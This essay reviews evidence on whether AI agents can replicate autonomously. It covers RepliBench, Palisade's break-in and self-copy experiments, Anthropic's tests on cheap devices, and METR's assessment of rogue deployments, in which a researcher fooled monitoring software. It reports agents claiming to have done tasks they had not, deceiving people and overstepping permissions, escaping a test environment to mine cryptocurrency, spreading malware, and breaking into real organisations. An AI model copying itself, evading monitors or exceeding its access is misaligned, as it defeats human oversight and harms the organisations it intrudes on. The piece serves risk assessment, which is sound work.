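Ransomware, botnets and North Korea's IT scheme have survived policing partly because new people keep starting them. A single line of AI copies is more like one ransomware group than like the whole industry, and individual groups disappear all the time. If nobody launched or leaked other AIs, the line would have to survive entirely by replacing its own lost copies. Eliminating it would achieve little, though, if people kept launching new ones, just as closing one ransomware group does little to stop ransomware.

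## What have AI agents managed so far?

In laboratory tests, AI agents have broken into machines, installed working AI models on them and, in some cases, had those models repeat the process. These agents had time horizons of hours, far short of the weeks-long threshold for rogue replication as a whole, so parts of it can become possible before the rest. There is much less evidence that agents can earn enough to cover their own costs, and METR found in early 2026 that they couldn't yet withstand a determined effort to shut them down.

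### Testing the parts separately

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* split autonomous replication into four abilities and set AI agents separate tasks for each:

- obtaining the model's weights from a protected environment
- installing the model on new machines
- obtaining the money or computing power to run more copies
- keeping hold of those machines for long periods while avoiding human control

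The institute, a government body, wrote 20 families of tasks and ran them in a closed environment, simulating outside services such as payment processors where it could.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of nine. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this model as managing software tasks of about an hour and a half. The benchmark's scoring is generous because it measures the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. An agent that got a task right on only 7% of attempts would still score just over 50%.

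The agents did well at renting servers and sending cryptocurrency, where the interfaces are clear. They struggled to get past realistic protections on a model's weights and to set up copies that would keep running. In the accompanying paper, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

As with METR's threshold, a model that falls short on RepliBench probably can't replicate, but one that can do all the tasks might still fail to combine them. RepliBench's advantage is that it tests abilities replication plainly needs. However, some agents claimed to have finished tasks they hadn't started, and others noticed that the setting was simulated and refused to continue, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

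*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute later measured a rise in success on self-replication tests, from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously.

### From 6% to 81% in nine months

Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, tested the steps in sequence. They built target machines with one deliberate weakness each and no additional defences. Each agent had to break into a machine, copy a complete AI model onto it and start the model. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered a request.

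Success rose steeply from one model to the next. The table leaves out runs in which the agent refused the task.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 h 20 min | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min (Codex-Max version) | 0 of 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 6 of 37 (16%) |
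| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5 h 42 min | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 h | 29 of 36 (81%) |

The Opus 4 horizon comes from a comment on *tdko's Shortform*, and the Opus 4.5 horizon comes from METR, as quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. METR changed its task suite in January 2026, so the older and newer horizons aren't strictly comparable.

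Even so, ranking these models by time horizon gives nearly the same order as ranking them by success at copying. The only exception is Opus 4, which did slightly better than two OpenAI models with longer horizons, but two successes in 36 runs are too few to draw a conclusion from.

The time horizon was a poor guide to how large each improvement would be. It grew from five hours for Opus 4.5 to twelve for Opus 4.6, while the success rate rose fivefold, from 16% to 81%. On METR's curve with b = 1, those rates would suggest tasks of about 25 hours and three hours, although both models did the same job. An average over many tasks changes gradually, but success on a single task can jump once a model gets past the step that was stopping it. Opus 4.5 started the copied model in 26 of its 37 runs but got it to answer in only six, while Opus 4.6 started it in 34 of 36 and got an answer in 29.

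When the agents failed, it was rarely because they couldn't break in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but copied the model's files across in only eight. The break-ins succeeded partly because Air and colleagues had made the targets easy to break into, so the results are better evidence about installing a model than about hacking.

The 81% is not the chance that a leading model copies itself, for two reasons. First, the Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). Second, models can refuse, as GPT-5.4 did in 46 of its 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 15% of all its runs.

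The first of these also complicates the use of time horizons. If a leading model escaped only by installing a weaker one elsewhere, the weaker model would have to earn money and survive. The relevant time horizon would then be the weaker model's, which could be much shorter.

### Open models that copy themselves

Qwen3.5-122B copied its own weights in 19% of the runs it didn't refuse. The much smaller Qwen3.6-27B reached 33%, the same rate as GPT-5.4, and ran on a single chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

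In one demonstration, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the Finnish copy spread to India. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes with no human help, and Air and colleagues ended the test while the last copy was still working. This shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one succeeds. In a separate test in which the agents had to launch the next attack themselves, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in two of 32 runs.

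Air and colleagues split the job between two agents for the open models. The first broke in and started the second, which did the copying with a fresh memory. More runs failed at this handover than at any other step. Qwen3.5-122B took full control of the target in 30 of 47 runs, but a second agent got going in only half of those. Runs that stalled after the handover usually did so because the agent ran out of working memory or a file transfer took too long. Two agents could therefore share the job, and better handover software might raise the success rate without better models.

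Agents could copy themselves onto machines they already controlled even earlier. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, copied itself in 70% of attempts when given access to the target machine.

### How much the Palisade results prove

Security experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought the result was real but less alarming than it sounds. The researchers had told the agents to replicate, given them tools and directed them to machines with many security flaws. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence called it a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. He was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up ordinary attacks than about a leading model roaming the internet, which he thought would need too much computing power to be feasible.

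Air and colleagues concede much of this. Real companies run several layers of defence, and real machines rarely expose their passwords as these did. The agents also had the target's location. Outside the laboratory, an agent would first have to find a reachable, vulnerable machine with a suitable chip, and Air and colleagues think this search would probably be the main bottleneck.

The two sides differ more over detection. Live Science's experts expected the transfer of such large files to raise suspicion, since Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes. Air and colleagues reply that companies that work with AI move files of this size all the time. They also cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion, while one replication took 30 to 60 minutes. An agent that tried once an hour and succeeded 6% of the time would make about 14 copies in ten days, provided it never ran out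 of suitable targets. It probably would run out, since few servers on the open internet have the right chips, so how quickly it found new targets would matter more than how quickly it copied itself.

### Anthropic's test with cheap devices

A model that could run on household gadgets would have many more devices it could copy itself to. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 12 October 2026) reports experiments by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. It concludes that small models might be able to copy themselves onto devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes within months.

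The first experiment tested whether a small model could set up AI software on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights) succeeded on eight of nine hardware types. It was installing a different model, not itself. According to Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B was installing Llama 3.1 8B, which is similar in size.

Zhou and Freeman also showed that cheap devices could run a larger model together. They split a Google model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes, which they bought for about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, or about 43 minutes for a 1,000-token message. The researchers divided up the model themselves, so this tested the hardware.

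The most complete test used eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. An agent had to find the other machines, copy a model to each and get it running. GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model, was the only open-weight model to complete the whole process. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*) and seven in the other (Wallstreetcn). Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. METR's list of measured models, as updated to May 2026, doesn't include GLM-5.2, so we have no METR time horizon to compare with this result.

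When small models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The copies improved without having a longer horizon. Human enterprises benefit in the same way when they write down their methods for newcomers.

Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, but called the estimate rough.

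### Did anything replicate itself?

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, replied that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, even though they were "engineered to succeed." Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers told the agents to spread, that the researchers' own software launched the agents, and that the target machines required no login.

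The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register. It also lists limits stated in Anthropic's own post. Zhou and Freeman treated the result as an upper bound on real-world success because the targets needed no login. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout because the simulated devices were too small to hold it.

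That last point is the most damaging, because GLM-5.2 spread a model with 8 billion parameters, and none of the smaller models tested could complete the process alone. Switching off the server would probably have stopped the spread, so the test network had an off switch, which a self-copying AI is supposed to lack. Kurtzer is right that the experiment didn't show a model replicating itself.

The Palisade experiments answer some of these objections, since their Qwen models had to break in and copied their own weights. But those models needed a data-centre chip. Neither experiment showed the combination Zhou and Freeman warned about, a model that could both fit on a cheap device and direct its own spread.

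*Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports some of the research's estimates for such a spread. Each copy would take a day or more. Kimwolf, a real botnet made up mostly of off-brand television boxes, infected more than two million devices. A network that size would have only about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's high-end H100 chips. Growing from one device to two million would take 21 doublings, or about nine weeks at three days each. Defenders would have that long to notice large files passing between devices that don't normally communicate, and internet providers could quarantine affected customers.

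### Earning

The agents in these copying experiments did not have to earn money, because the researchers supplied the machines. On RepliBench's financial tasks, agents had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money, but all of them failed the simulated identity check for opening an ordinary financial account. The AI Security Institute expected that agents would therefore need human helpers to access the financial system, as North Korea's IT workers did. It also expected scores on the identity check to improve substantially as models got better at producing images.

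Running a business requires an agent to do many such tasks for weeks while dealing with real customers. In Project Vend, which Anthropic described in June 2025, Claude managed an automated shop in the company's office for about a month. That is long for an AI test, but the information technology companies that Estrin and colleagues studied took about eight months to break even. Anthropic also provided the premises and the model, so even a large profit would not have made the shop self-sustaining.

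The prices in Air and colleagues' paper give a rough idea of how much a rogue copy would need to earn. At $1 to $2 an hour, running Qwen3.6-27B around the clock costs $24 to $48 a day. A replication takes no more than an hour, so the computing power to make another copy costs at most about $2, far below the $100 assumed in the earlier example of growth. At $2 a copy, a daily surplus of ten cents per copy would pay to replace 5% of the copies every day, not counting the cost of opening new accounts.

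If copying is that cheap, the most important question is whether a copy can cover its running costs at all, and none of the tests described here measured that. A model that can install itself on a server may have no way to find customers, and Epoch AI found that even much stronger models fell short of an employee's standard on Epoch's everyday work.

An agent could avoid paying rent for computing power by stealing it. The worm that Guan and colleagues built does this by running its model on the machines it has taken over. According to Live Science, researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba said in December 2025 that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. But that agent was using machines that somebody else paid for, and we can't tell from one incident whether it could have kept going.

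The computing power of stolen household devices would be worth very little. Two million devices would be equivalent to 40 H100 chips, which would rent for $2,400 to $3,840 a day at $5 to $8 an hour for two. If each copy needed 15 devices, the network could hold about 133,000 copies, each with two or three cents' worth of computing power a day. A copy might still do work worth more than that, but at a third of a token a second, it couldn't do much. Such a network might be very hard to remove even if it earned almost nothing, since its copies would have no rent to pay.

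### Surviving a shutdown effort

The best evidence about survival comes from inside the AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May 2026.

METR asked whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defined as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust.

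METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that a rogue deployment wouldn't have been "robust" because agents couldn't have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

METR found that agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in rewriting a program or finding security flaws. On MirrorCode, a benchmark METR made with Epoch AI, agents had to recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, and they succeeded on some that would take people weeks. The same agents were significantly weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and anticipating an opponent's actions, all of which an agent needs when people are trying to shut it down.

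METR also tested the companies' defences. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors could not read the researcher's private planning notes, and would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had. METR found that the most advanced models needed to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so a current model that tried the same thing would have to leave such notes.

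METR's finding about agents inside a company's own network doesn't show how long an agent would last on rented servers in several countries. An agent hidden in a company's network doesn't have to earn money, because its host unknowingly pays for the computing power, but the host owns every machine and may be able to read the agent's reasoning. An agent on rented servers would have to earn enough to pay for its computing power, but no single investigator could read its notes or switch off all its machines. Being bad at anticipating opponents would presumably hurt an agent anywhere.

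Companies could also influence what METR published. Each could withdraw without explanation before approving the use of its private information, and could ask METR to remove details. METR acknowledged that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't defend solidly and that weren't particularly relevant to its main assessment. It stood by its conclusions, but they describe models from February and March 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

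### Would an agent try?

METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. But agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish the job or appear to have finished it.

Replication could begin in the same way, as a means to some ordinary end. In an experiment described in SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, Anthropic asked three instances of the same Claude model to convert a shared program to a different programming language, and gave them competing objectives. The agents attacked each other with malware that copied itself. Only the malware spread, not Claude, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a model would try to preserve itself. But it suggests that an agent might start something self-replicating without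 wanting to escape.

### The summer 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations during tests. Common Dreams reported that an OpenAI model had got into two outside companies, and that three Anthropic models had gained unauthorised access to organisations Anthropic didn't name.

The OpenAI model reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the company's testing partner, the test environment was connected to the internet, and the models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Both companies were testing their models without the extra safeguards they put on public versions.

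These incidents weaken the objection that the agents in the Palisade experiments faced only targets designed to be easy. Here, the models got into organisations that nobody had prepared for a test. The OpenAI case also shows that an agent can break through a barrier its developer expected to hold.

These incidents are weaker evidence about whether an agent could keep operating outside human control. An agent that gets into a system once must then avoid discovery every day to stay there. The agents in these incidents were still running on their developers' machines, so the developers could stop them by ending the test. The Anthropic incident is also weak evidence about motive, because the models had been told that none of it was real.

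### Did task length predict the order?

Agents managed copying first, and at much shorter time horizons than a threshold of weeks would suggest. Agents with a horizon of about an hour and a half occasionally installed working copies. Those with a horizon of just under six hours did so in a third of runs, and those with about 12 hours did so in most runs. If "weeks" means 80 hours, the model that succeeded in 81% of runs had a horizon less than a sixth as long as the threshold. This is consistent with METR's 2025 argument, which was about the whole of rogue replication. But an evaluator who used the same threshold for copying alone would have missed agents gaining this ability.

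If task length were the main obstacle, agents should have started earning money just as early. Much of the work in the human enterprises was made up of jobs lasting minutes or hours, and most of these are short enough for an agent that can do six-hour software tasks. Yet the evidence that agents can earn money is still mostly limited to separate steps, such as renting a server or persuading a simulated donor. Survival also lagged, even though agents could already do some software work that would take people weeks.

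Copying is different because an agent can tell at once whether it worked: the new copy either answers or doesn't. The test machines also did nothing to resist. It takes longer to find out whether a customer is satisfied, and an investigator tries to keep the agent from learning that it has been noticed. Feedback and opposition fit the observed order better than task length in hours does.

Part of that order may come from what researchers chose to test. A copying experiment takes an afternoon and a few rented machines, while a fair test of earning would take months and involve real customers. Agents may therefore be better at earning than the published results suggest. This doubt applies less to survival, because METR assessed it directly, with unusually good access, and found that the agents fell short. METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026. The longest measured time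 horizon has grown from about 12 hours to about 40 since the first assessment, so a second one could show whether agents have also become harder to shut down.
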